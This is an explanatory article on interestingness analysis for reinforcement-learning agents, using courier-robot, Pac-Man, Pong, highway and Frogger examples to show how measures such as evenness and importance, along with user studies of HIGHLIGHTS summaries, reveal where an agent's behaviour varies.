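# Interestingness analysis of reinforcement-learning agents: finding where behaviour varies and under which conditions

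## Trained agents, their traces and what an average score hides

Interestingness analysis is a way of studying computer programs that have learned a task by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. Most of these programs now make their decisions with neural networks that nobody can simply read, so a prospective user has trouble telling when a program will do well and when it will fail. The analyst records the program at work, computes one or more numbers for every moment of the recording, such as how strongly the program favoured the action it took, and uses them to find the moments that deserve a person's attention. Pedro Sequeira and Melinda Gervasio of the research institute SRI International developed the approach with several colleagues in a series of papers that began in 2019. They took the name from data mining, where analysts rank the patterns they find by "interestingness".

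### How a reinforcement-learning agent works

At each timestep, a reinforcement-learning agent receives a description of its situation, usually written s, and picks an action a. The environment then returns a number, called the reward, and the next situation. During training, the agent tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward over a whole run, without being told which actions are right. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. Many policies assign a probability to every action, written π(a|s), and the agent draws from those probabilities.

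In a simple example, a courier robot is in a corridor of four cells, numbered from west to east. It can move north, east, south or west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Moving east out of cell 4 puts the parcel through a hatch, earns a reward of 10 and ends the run. Every other move earns nothing.

Because the reward comes only at the end, the robot needs some way to tell good positions from bad ones before it gets there. The value function does this job. V(s) is the reward still to come, on average, from situation s if the agent keeps to its policy, with later rewards counted for less:

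V(s) = average of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁ is the reward for the next move, r₂ is the reward for the move after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, but distant rewards count almost in full when γ is close to 1. For a robot that always goes east with γ = 0.9, cell 4 is worth 10, cell 3 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, cell 2 is worth 8.1 and cell 1 is worth 7.29.

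Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. In cell 3, Q for east is 9. Going west takes the robot to cell 2, which is worth 8.1. Discounting that by one step gives a Q for west of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Going north bumps the robot into the wall and leaves it in cell 3, so Q for north is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

These values are easy to work out by hand in a corridor of four cells, but a real agent has only estimates of them. Training fits the estimates to the situations the agent meets, so they may be badly wrong in situations it seldom met. This matters because most interestingness measures are calculated from the agent's own estimates. Not every agent has all of these estimates. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the action probabilities directly, while value-based algorithms learn V or Q and derive the action from that.

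### What a trace contains

There is now a door between cells 2 and 3, which is open on half of the runs. When it is shut, the only way round is a side passage a dozen cells long that starts from cell 2. The robot observes its own cell and the state of the door, and a run ends after 20 moves whether or not the parcel has arrived.

A trace is the recording of one such run, timestep by timestep. These are the first two timesteps from each of two traces of the same robot, with invented numbers:

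| Door | Cell | Action taken | Reward | Probability of north, east, south, west | V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 1 | east | 0 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 7.2 |
| open | 2 | east | 0 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 8.0 |
| shut | 1 | east | 0 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.4 |
| shut | 2 | south | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.4 |

Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, divide such data into external and internal. The observation, action and reward are external, because anyone who watches the robot and knows the rules of the task can record them. The action probabilities and value estimates are internal, and an analyst can get them only by querying the agent's networks at every step. In the first timestep of the two runs above, the robot takes the same action in the same cell and receives no reward, but the internal data differ sharply between the runs, before anything has gone wrong.

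This analysis requires access to the agent's internals. Someone who has only a video of the agent, or who can use it only through a company's interface, does not have the internal columns. Sequeira and Gervasio had full access to agents they had trained themselves, and recorded 1,000 traces of each.

### What the average hides

People usually summarise an agent by averaging its score, the total reward of a run, over many runs. Suppose three courier robots each make 100 runs, 50 with the door open and 50 with it shut. The scuffing robot always delivers but damages every parcel, so it gets 5 instead of 10. The dropping robot loses half of its parcels at random, whether the door is open or shut. The open-door robot, whose traces are in the table above, delivers every parcel when the door is open and none when it is shut.

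| Robot | Mean score, door open | Mean score, door shut | Mean of all runs | Standard deviation of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scuffing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| dropping | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| open-door | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

All three robots have the same overall mean. Reporting the spread as well distinguishes the scuffing robot but not the other two, which have identical histograms of fifty tens and fifty zeros. Only splitting the scores by whether the door was open separates them. In a building where the door is shut nine times out of ten, the dropping robot still averages 5, while the open-door robot falls to 1. The open-door robot is also easier to deal with, since its owner can keep the door open or train it further on the detour.

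In *When Does Test-Time Physical Diagnosis Pay?*, Zhang (2026) evaluated a simulated four-legged robot at three points in its training, with ten episodes each time. The mean returns were 363, 272 and 389. All three were below the study's required minimum of 400, so Zhang stopped investigating that robot. But few episodes had returns near these means. Most returned about 190, while two, one and two of the ten came close to 950. The mean alone can't distinguish this policy from one that consistently returns about 350. Two clusters of scores suggest that something differs between the runs, but they don't show what it is.

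In another result from the same paper, the condition that separates successes from failures is known because the experimenter built it in. A fixed classifier had to choose between two strategies for a machine whose hidden physical condition had changed, using the available evidence about the change. It chose correctly 81 times out of 96, an accuracy of 0.84. All 15 errors fell among the 30 decisions for which the more easily obtained kinds of evidence had been removed and the classifier had to rely on the full recording. It gave the same answer on all 30 and was right on half, because the correct answers were evenly split between the two strategies. The specific problem was that the recordings fed to the classifier lay far outside the range of its training data. Zhang notes that someone who saw only the 0.84 might conclude that the classifier had learned imperfectly and train it more.

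A change of starting point can have a similar effect. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies that follow written instructions, first from the standard starting positions and then from disturbed states, partway through a task that had already gone wrong. One policy, UnifoLM, succeeded 98.83% of the time from the standard starts and 48.00% from the disturbed states. Another, π0.5, fell from 94.17% to 64.40%, so the ranking of the two reversed. Part of the drop comes from selection, because the benchmark kept only disturbed states from which a group of reference policies recovered in 10% to 90% of trials. The reversal may also depend on where the disturbed states came from. Many came from particular policies' own failures, and on the benchmark's other platform, policies did far worse on states from their own failures than other policies did on the same states. Even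 so, the success rates from the standard starts would not have let anyone predict either policy's rate from the disturbed states.

Average scores in this field may be taken over one agent's episodes, over training runs or over benchmark tasks, and these cases are easy to confuse. In the gene-therapy simulation of *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), 50 training runs of one algorithm, differing only in random seed, produced a dense cluster of poor agents and a broad band of better ones. This variation is between agents, and picking a good one may be enough to deal with it. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) warns that an algorithm's higher average across benchmark tasks can hide its failure on particular problems. Interestingness analysis mostly concerns variation within a single trained agent, whose policy stays fixed while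 its circumstances change.

### Entropy and evenness

If the analyst knows that the door matters, splitting the scores by door is enough. But tasks have many features, and nobody knows beforehand which ones matter. Ten features that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 runs could not cover them all. Numbers computed from the traces might narrow the search, and the simplest measures how uncertain the policy's choice of action is.

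The starting point is entropy, a standard measure of how widely a set of probabilities spreads. For n actions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

where an action of probability 0 contributes nothing. Entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log n, when all the actions are equally likely. Dividing by this maximum gives evenness, J = H / log n, which always lies between 0 and 1 and comes out the same whatever the base of the logarithm. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took it from the ecologist Evelyn Pielou, who proposed it in 1966 to describe how equally the species in a habitat share its population. Ecologists have never settled on it. They dispute which of at least 14 measures of evenness is best, according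 to *Generalizing the isothermal efficiency by using Gaussian distributions*, so the choice of this one is partly a convention.

The courier robot has four actions, so its maximum entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is log₂ 4 = 2. In cell 1 with the door shut, it goes east with probability 0.70 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.10. East contributes 0.70 × 0.515 = 0.360 and each of the others contributes 0.10 × 3.322 = 0.332, which gives an entropy of 1.357 and an evenness of 1.357 / 2 = 0.68. In front of the shut door, all four probabilities are 0.25, so the entropy is 2 and the evenness is 1. With the door open, the robot goes east with probability 0.97, which gives an entropy of 0.242 and an evenness of 0.12.

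A policy that prefers one action seven times out of ten has an evenness of 0.68, which is nearer to the undecided end of the scale despite the fairly strong preference. Evenness also depends on the number of actions. If the favourite stays at 0.70 and the remainder is spread equally over 17 other actions, evenness is about 0.51.

Suppose an analyst who knows nothing about the door sorts all the open-door robot's timesteps by evenness. The highest values all come from runs with the door shut, and an analyst who looks at a few of those runs will notice what they share. Sorting by evenness only reduces the amount of material to look through, and the analyst still has to identify the condition. Averaging evenness over all the runs would lose even that benefit because, like averaging the scores, it would hide the differences between runs.

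It is easy to make the method fail. Suppose the robot pushes east against the shut door with probability 0.97, as it does when the door is open. Evenness is then 0.12 in both cases and does not flag the door, because it measures how concentrated the policy is, not whether the favoured action is good. The value estimates might still reveal the failure if training produced low values for a shut door. If they also stay at 8, neither internal column shows a problem, even though the parcel does not move. Whether a measure detects a failure therefore depends on the kind of failure, which the analyst does not know in advance.

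### The question, and its place among explanations

The questions here are where an agent's behaviour varies, under which conditions it varies, and whether numbers computed from its traces can help a person find those variations. Sequeira and colleagues call the conditions "competency-controlling conditions", meaning the features of a task on which an agent's success or manner of acting depends. They argue that test statistics, and even a list of the actions an agent will choose in given circumstances, don't give the user a full picture of its capabilities and limits. The example of the courier robots supports their point about statistics. Whether interestingness measures supply the missing information has to be tested, and the robot that pushes confidently at a shut door is reason enough not to assume that they do.

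Interestingness analysis belongs to explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in this field and groups methods by what they explain. Some explain a single action, for instance by marking the parts of a game screen that most influenced the choice. Others explain a sequence of actions, often by comparing what the agent did with what would have happened if it had chosen differently. This is the smallest group, with 13 works. The rest explain the policy as a whole, for example by replacing the network with a decision tree that a person can read or by summarising the agent's behaviour in a few clips.

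Saulières's survey classifies the work of Sequeira and Gervasio mainly as policy summary. Their 2023 paper also appears under single actions, because it uses SHAP, a technique that divides a prediction among the input features that produced it. Listing it in both places is fair, because a search for conditions begins with the whole policy, where many traces are needed to show that behaviour varies, and ends at particular moments that someone has to look at and understand. The survey has no heading for methods that look for conditions. It also gives little basis for judging which method finds them best, because only 55 of the 238 works it counts as fully within the field compare their explanations with those of another method.

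## Pac-Man and Pong agents judged by one measure, importance

In 2018, shortly before Sequeira and Gervasio began their series, two groups of researchers tried to use a single number to pick out the revealing moments in an agent's runs. Both began by observing that in most situations it hardly matters what the agent does next. A driver on an empty highway can slow down a little or drift slightly to one side without consequence, but has to brake when the car ahead suddenly brakes. Someone who sees only situations where the choice matters might learn most of what there is to know about the driver in a few minutes.

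### The gap between the best and the worst action

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, called this property importance and computed it from the agent's own estimates:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The maximum and minimum are over all actions available in situation s. Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor used the same formula in 2013 to decide when an agent that could give only a limited amount of advice should advise another that was still learning.

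In cell 3 of the courier robot's corridor, the best move, east, has a Q-value of 9 and the worst, west, has 7.29, so importance is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. This is low because the robot can make up for a wrong move in a step or two. If an open stairwell replaced the south wall, a robot going south would fall and the run would end without a reward. Q for south would drop to 0 and importance would rise to 9. The robot would still go east and V(s) would still be 9, so neither its behaviour nor its value estimate would reveal the stairwell. Importance measures how much the agent estimates it would lose by making the worst move instead of the best, however unlikely it is to make that move.

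### From importance to a set of clips

Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, uses importance to build a behaviour summary, a short selection of clips that stands for everything the agent does. With the settings of their experiments, it works as follows:

1. Run the agent for 50 games, always keeping the latest 40 timesteps in memory.
2. Compute the importance of the situation at every timestep.
3. Give the situation a place in the summary if there are fewer than five clips so far, or if it is more important than the least important one there, which then drops out.
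4. Save the clip ten timesteps later, so that it shows 29 timesteps before the important one and 10 after it.
5. Consider no new situation until 50 timesteps after the last one chosen.

The waiting period keeps clips from overlapping, but a situation of importance 3 that gets into the summary early on blocks one of importance 9 that follows 20 timesteps later. Sorting a finished recording by importance would avoid this, but would require storing the recording.

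The most important situations also tend to resemble one another. Suppose a five-clip summary of a Pac-Man agent has four narrow escapes from ghosts, with importance 90, 85, 80 and 75, and one approach to a power pellet, with importance 40. The agent then makes a fifth escape, with importance 78. HIGHLIGHTS drops the power pellet and shows five escapes. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV first finds the clip most similar to the new one, for instance by the distance between lists of features describing the two situations, and compares importance only with that clip. If the most similar clip is the escape with importance 80, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV leaves out the new escape and keeps the power pellet.

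### Choosing the better Pac-Man player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. They trained the agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants recruited online watched summaries of two agents side by side, with the score hidden, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

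In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and clips from the start of play. With HIGHLIGHTS, their odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times those with the opening clips and 2.4 times those with random clips. For individual pairs of agents, HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random clips only when comparing the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game agent. The opening clips misled people most about the pair that should have been easiest to judge. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early in the game, and one participant expected its risky turns to make it die before its rival.

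In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaced the opening clips. For the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the plain version. The difference was not significant for the other two pairs. Many participants explained their choice by a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent, a failure that the summary included because its clips were more varied.

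These are good results for such a simple formula, but the task was to rank agents, which average scores already do. The experimenters even used those scores to decide which answers were correct. Participants did not have to identify where the 400-game agent failed or what caused the failures. The usefulness of importance also depends on the quality of the agent. Participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries to the others only for the best-trained agent. Amir and Amir suspect that the weaker agents' Q estimates were too inaccurate to pick out the right moments, which would make the measure least effective for the agents that most need inspection.

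### Critical states in Pong and on a highway

The second group, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, looked for situations in which the agent strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. They defined these critical states in two ways. In the first, Q for the best action exceeds the average Q of all actions by more than a chosen threshold. The second uses only the policy and requires the entropy of its action probabilities to be below a threshold. By contrast, it was maximum entropy that exposed the courier robot's shut door.

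The entropy definition works only for some agents. An agent trained purely for reward may settle on one action in almost every situation, which makes almost every situation look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards the agent for acting randomly, so that it commits to one action only where the choice affects the outcome. Even then, they found the Q-based definition more reliable, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of its environment.

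Their first study used Pong, with 72 participants in six groups, but no trained agent. The researchers assembled sets of critical states by hand, each set with at most one fault, to see which faults people notice. One group saw a faultless set, and another saw a set in which the paddle moved the wrong way. A third saw a set that lacked a critical state, as if the policy had not learned that that state mattered. Two more saw sets that included a harmless situation, and the last group read only that the policy wins 95% of the time. Participants then said in which of six situations they would take control themselves.

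A wrong action reduced trust sharply. A missing or superfluous critical state did not reduce it significantly, though people in those groups took control slightly more often. With about 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the weak response to the missing state is a problem for any method that shows people only what the agent considers important, because viewers have to notice omissions themselves. Almost half of those who saw a faultless set of critical states would still have taken control in the kind of situation they had just watched the policy handle correctly.

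The second study, with 60 participants, compared two trained policies driving on a simulated highway. (*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an early paper by Sequeira and Gervasio, mistakenly attributes this comparison to the Pong study.) One policy had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once every 700 timesteps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed nearly as rarely, once every 640 timesteps, but it failed in a few simple traffic scenes that the first had mastered. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 timesteps of each policy, sorted the most critical tenth into ten clusters and showed some participants the most critical situation from each cluster. Other participants saw a one-minute recording or ten random situations.

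People who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the stronger one, while the other two groups showed no such difference. Trust ratings followed the same pattern, but not significantly. However, people who saw critical states were also less inclined to intervene overall, even with the policy that failed in simple scenes. This study addresses where behaviour varies more directly than the Pac-Man study does, because people had to judge particular scenes, for which averages would have been little help.

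### Three versions of the gap

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to neural-network agents that played the Atari version of Pac-Man, and had to change the formula. The earlier game had at most four actions, but the Atari controller has nine, and some of them, such as "left" and "up-left", are interchangeable in many places. Two of the three agents seldom tried some actions, so their estimates for those actions could be arbitrarily low, which made the worst Q-value meaningless. Huber and colleagues instead used the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

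The choice of formula matters, as cell 3 of the corridor shows:

| Around cell 3 | Q for east, north, west, south | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walls north and south | 9, 8.1, 7.29, 8.1 | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| stairwell south | 9, 8.1, 7.29, 0 | 9 | 2.90 | 0.90 |
| stairwells north, west and south | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 6.75 | 9 |

The original formula gives the same result whether one move would end badly or three would. The version by Huber and colleagues uses the gap between the two highest-rated moves, so a single bad move doesn't affect it. It also works poorly with the duplicate moves that prompted it. If an agent rates "left" and "up-left" equally highly, the gap is close to 0 however badly every other move would end.

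*Know your Trajectory* (2025) generalises the objection about the single stairwell, arguing that a large gap between action values means less when several actions are good. It therefore adds a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, estimated by rescaling V(s) between its lowest and highest values. This favours situations where V(s) predicts success, which is the opposite of what someone looking for failures needs.

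### Adding saliency maps and reward decomposition

A clip shows what the agent did but not why. Huber and colleagues tried to show why by adding saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that contributed most to the agent's decision. They trained one agent on the ordinary score, rewarded another only for power pellets and gave a third a heavy penalty for each death. The 133 participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or random ones, with or without the saliency maps overlaid in green.

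| Clips | Correct choice of the better agent, no maps | Correct choice, with maps |
|---|---|---|
| random | 54% | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 71% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned very little from random clips alone. The advantage of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significant without maps but not with them. When participants had to name the objects that mattered most to each agent, the advantage was clearer, and it was significant both with and without maps. The maps made no significant difference anywhere, though they may have helped people describe the agents' strategies in their own words (p = 0.088), mainly by showing that the agents attended to Pac-Man's immediate surroundings.

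Most participants did not mention the highlighting when they justified their answers. It was hard to follow in a moving video. Some people in the pilot studies also mistook attention spread over the whole screen for thoroughness, when the agent had not yet learned what to attend to.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the maps with reward decomposition. The agent learns a separate Q for each source of reward and adds them up to choose an action. A bar chart can show, for instance, that most of a simulated driver's expected reward for steering left comes from changing lanes and little comes from speed. Participants had to work out which of two sources of reward an agent preferred. After screening, 127 people judged driving agents and 159 judged Pac-Man agents.

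The bars improved people's answers in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS improved them only in Pac-Man, and only without the bars. On the highway it did no better than random clips, perhaps because the driving agents had few distinct ways of behaving. Overall, people did no better with bars on important situations than with bars on random ones. Important situations may have helped with agents whose preferences were nearly balanced. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 55% of the time with bars on important situations and 44% with bars on random ones, but the margins of error overlap widely.

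The bars succeeded partly because of the task. The question was which reward source the agent preferred, and the bars show the agent's expected reward from each source. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have suited the question too well. A question about when the agent fails might have produced a different ranking.

### What importance leaves out

The courier robot gives all four moves the same probability when it is in front of the shut door. If its Q estimates are also close together, importance is near 0 there, and HIGHLIGHTS fills the summary with runs in which the door is open. Importance is also near 0 whenever an agent expects to lose whatever it does. So if the agent's estimates are right, importance is high when a failure can still be prevented and low once it is certain. Even when a clip shows a failure, the viewer still has to work out which feature of the task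 caused it.

Importance is also a poor measure of an agent's uncertainty about which action to take. If the Q estimates for four actions are 9, 8.9, 0 and 0, importance is 9, the same as when only one action is safe. Evenness does reflect the uncertainty, with a value of 0.5 for a policy that splits its choices equally between the first two actions.

The formula also doesn't account for how often a situation occurs. A situation that arises once in 50 games is ranked by the same measure as one that arises every minute, and a rare situation with a small gap never appears in a summary. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes chose an agent based on a single event, and they wanted summaries to show how likely each situation is. They also suggested that someone comparing two agents might learn more from situations where the agents would act differently.

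Later papers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compared it with a tool that people use to search for an agent's faults, choosing HIGHLIGHTS because it takes little compute and had already helped people understand agents. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline for written summaries. Sequeira and Gervasio also built on it to make video clips of agents playing Frogger, but they did not choose every clip by the largest gap in Q.

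## Three Frogger agents and what viewers learned about them

Importance measures only how much the choice of action matters in a situation. Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019) wanted to analyse the same agent in many ways. Their framework, described in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, searches the agent's history for "interestingness elements", which are kinds of situation at an extreme of some analysis, such as those the agent visits most or least often. They hoped these elements would show a user what strategy the agent has learned, what it prefers and when it could use advice. Sequeira and Gervasio then showed part of the framework's output to people watching three agents play the video game Frogger, and reported the results in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (final version 2020).

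### Counting visits in a table

The framework is for agents that keep their estimates in a table, with a row for each situation and a column for each action. This is practical only when there are few situations. The Frogger agents observe only what lies to the north, south, east and west of the frog. In each direction, they observe one of six things: empty ground, water, a car, a log, a lilypad or the edge of the playing area. That allows at most 6⁴ = 1,296 situations, and each agent met fewer than 400 of them.

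Such an agent already stores Q(s,a), and V(s) is simply the highest Q in the row for s. The framework adds three counts, which the agent updates as it plays:

- n(s), how often it has visited situation s
- n(s,a), how often it has taken action a there
- n(s,a,s′), how often situation s′ came next when it did

Dividing the third count by the second gives an estimate of how likely each outcome is:

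P̂(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a)

If the frog has jumped north towards a log 200 times in a given situation and landed on it 190 times, the estimated probability of landing is 0.95.

These counts are useful only because the same situations recur. An agent that observes full camera images would hardly ever see exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2022, when they replaced the elements with measures for neural networks.

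The framework's analyses have three levels. The first covers the task as the agent experienced it, the second covers the agent's interaction with the task, and the third, called meta-analysis, combines data from the other two. The test with viewers included only some of the elements.

| Level | Analysis | What it picks out | Shown to viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| task | transition certainty | actions with easily or barely predictable outcomes | no |
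| task | reward | actions that bring unusually high or low rewards | no |
| interaction | frequency | the most and least visited situations | yes |
| interaction | frequency | how much of the task the agent has seen, how evenly, and which features occur together | no |
| interaction | execution certainty | situations where the agent nearly always acts the same way, or hardly ever does | yes |
| interaction | recency | situations the agent met early on but not lately | no |
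| interaction | value | unusually high or low Q, and situations where the agent's predictions err most or least | no |
| meta-analysis | transition value | minima and maxima of V | yes |
| meta-analysis | transition value | situations where the next step may change V a lot or a little | no |
| meta-analysis | sequence | likely paths to a maximum | yes |
| meta-analysis | contradiction | actions whose Q is out of line with their immediate reward, and goals the designer never intended | no |

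### The four analyses that viewers saw

The frequency analysis compares n(s) with two cut-offs. In the Frogger experiments, Sequeira and Gervasio called a situation frequent if the agent had visited it at least 15,000 times and infrequent if at most 150 times. They counted visits over 4,000 games, half played during training and half afterwards.

Execution certainty is the evenness of the agent's past actions in a situation. It uses the same formula as the example of the courier robot's shut door, but with the share n(s,a)/n(s) in place of the policy's probability π(a|s). If the robot has left a cell 200 times, going east 197 times and once in each of the other directions, evenness is 0.07. The study counted situations as certain at 0.1 or below and uncertain at 0.85 or above. Half of the counts come from training, so a situation can qualify as uncertain merely because the agent tried every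 action there before it had learned what to do.

The transition-value analysis compares V(s) with the value of every situation that has followed s. The situation s is a maximum if V(s) is higher than all of these values and a minimum if it is lower than all of them. For the best Frogger agent, the maxima were situations with the frog on a log and a lilypad straight ahead. The next jump earns the reward and puts a new frog at the bottom of the screen, where the value is lower. The agent's minima were the restart positions and the bottom corners. The framework treats maxima as goals the agent has learned and minima as situations it has learned to avoid. The second interpretation is slightly imprecise, since a restart position may be a minimum just because everything that can follow it is closer to a lilypad.

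A sequence connects the two. The analysis starts from a minimum and looks for the most likely path to a maximum, so that a viewer can watch the agent get from a poor position to a good one. The probability of a path should be the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(path) = P̂(s₁|s₀,a₁) × P̂(s₂|s₁,a₂) × … × P̂(sₙ|sₙ₋₁,aₙ)

The paper prints a sum here instead of a product, which is probably a misprint. Implementing the formula as printed could select the wrong path. Suppose one path has two steps with probability 0.9 each, and another has four steps with probability 0.5 each. The products are 0.81 and 0.06, so the first path is far more likely. The sums are 1.8 and 2.0, which would favour the second path, and neither can be a probability. Shortest-path algorithms add up step lengths, so to find the most likely path with one of them, each step needs the length −log P̂, which turns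 the product into a sum.

### From elements to clips

Sequeira and Gervasio turned elements into video by adapting HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that chose Pac-Man clips by importance. A clip lasts 21 timesteps, about five seconds, and fades in and out around the moment it was chosen to show, because viewers of a fast game otherwise had trouble telling which moment to notice. A sequence may last up to 80 timesteps. All the clips came from games played after training.

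When a summary already has its full number of clips and another candidate turns up, the program keeps the set for which this product is largest:

(largest distance between any two clips) × (smallest distance between any two clips)

In Frogger, the distance between two clips is the difference in game score between the moments they show. Suppose a summary has clips from moments with scores of 0, 100, 200 and 600, and a new candidate has a score of 400. The current set gives 600 × 100 = 60,000. Replacing the clip at 100 with the new one gives 600 × 200 = 120,000, the highest result of any swap, so the program makes it. The rule spreads the clips over early and late stages of the game. It uses only the score, not what is on the screen, so two clips with very different scores may still show the same manoeuvre.

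### Three agents, two of them flawed on purpose

In Frogger, the player moves a frog from the bottom of the screen across a road full of cars, over a strip of grass and then across a river by jumping from log to log. The goal is to reach the lilypads on the far side. The player completes a level by getting two frogs onto lilypads, and the cars and logs move faster on the next level. A player has three lives and loses one when a car hits the frog, when the frog falls into the river or drifts off the screen on a log, or when a level takes more than 100 moves. The frog cannot stand still. In these experiments, a game also ended after 300 timesteps.

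Sequeira and Gervasio gave their agents a reward of 5,000 for each lilypad, −200 for each death, −300 for running out of lives and −1 for each timestep. They trained each agent for 2,000 games and tested it for another 2,000. The agents differed as follows:

| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range for cars in its own lane, in pixels | 60 | 140 | 60 |
| Range for cars in the next lanes, in pixels | 40 | 120 | 40 |
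| Reward for a death in the river | −200 | −200 | −10,000 |
| Q of every action before training | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Mean level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost to the move limit | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |
| Lives lost per game | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The High-vision agent can see further than the others, but its observation includes only that a car is to the east, not how far away it is. Because its range is 140 pixels, a car more than three jumps away looks the same as one about to hit the frog. The agent becomes cautious, spends much of its time on the road and loses 70% of its lives by reaching the move limit.

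The paper credits this caution with reducing collisions, and High-vision lost fewer lives to cars in total than Optimized. But it also got far fewer frogs across. Optimized's average level of 4.6 requires at least 7.2 frogs per game, while High-vision's 2.0 requires at least 2. By those minimums, Optimized lost one frog to a car for every 14 to 16 that got across, and High-vision lost one for every 5 to 7, even though Optimized faced faster traffic.

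Fear-water's reward function is flawed because the penalty for dying in the river is twice the reward for reaching a lilypad. The agent therefore learned to avoid jumping towards the river at all. Its initial Q-values made this worse. For the other two agents, every untried action started with the same value as reaching a lilypad, which encouraged them to try everything, but Fear-water had no such encouragement. It can cross the road, but then it stays on the grass or goes back among the cars until it has lost all three lives, which happened in all 2,000 games.

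The analyses found differences between the agents before anyone watched a clip. Optimized had 33 situations in which it nearly always acted the same way, High-vision had 10 and Fear-water had 2. Optimized had the fewest infrequent situations, with 8, while High-vision had 20 and Fear-water had 35.

The contradiction analysis revealed the most about Fear-water. It compares the agent's maxima with a list of goals that the designer supplies, which in Frogger is any situation with a lilypad straight ahead. All the maxima of Optimized and High-vision were on the list, but none of Fear-water's three were. The situation Fear-water valued most was at the left edge of the grass strip, with water ahead and a car behind. This result shows that the agent had learned the wrong goal. The analysis requires a designer who can list the right goals beforehand, which is easy in Frogger. The viewers saw no clips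 based on contradictions.

### Eleven kinds of summary

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each $7.50. They excluded five participants who had answered at most two of the five quiz questions about Frogger correctly or had finished in under six minutes, which left 77.

Viewers judged 11 kinds of summary. Six kinds each contained four clips from one extreme of one analysis: maxima, minima, certain, uncertain, frequent or infrequent situations. Three kinds each contained two clips from each extreme of one analysis. Another had six clips, one for each of these situations, and the last showed a single sequence from a minimum to a maximum. Each viewer saw six kinds, chosen at random, so about 42 people judged each kind.

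Every page showed three videos side by side, one for each agent, in random positions and without the score, level or remaining lives. The instructions called the agents "players" so that participants would think they were watching people. They also described the players on each page as different from the ones before, so that participants would not carry over what they had learned.

After watching, viewers ticked the regions of the screen where each player usually spent more time and those where it needed more practice. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the player could reach advanced levels and that it needed help. Finally, they rated how confident they were in their answers. They were told to judge how each player would do in general, not just in the clips. This task is closer to what a prospective user needs than the one in the Pac-Man study, which was to choose the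 better of two agents.

None of the 11 kinds used random clips or clips chosen by importance, the earlier single measure. The study can therefore compare the elements with each other, but it can't establish whether viewers learn more from any of them than from those clips.

### Comparing answers with performance

Sequeira and Gervasio checked whether the answers were correct against statistics from the 2,000 test games. They used the mean level reached to check the ratings for advanced levels, and the number of lives lost per game to check the ratings for help. For the question about time, they used the share of time spent in each region, and for the question about practice, the number of deaths in each region.

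For most comparisons, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If P is the set derived from the answers, Q the set derived from the games and M the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where H is entropy. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

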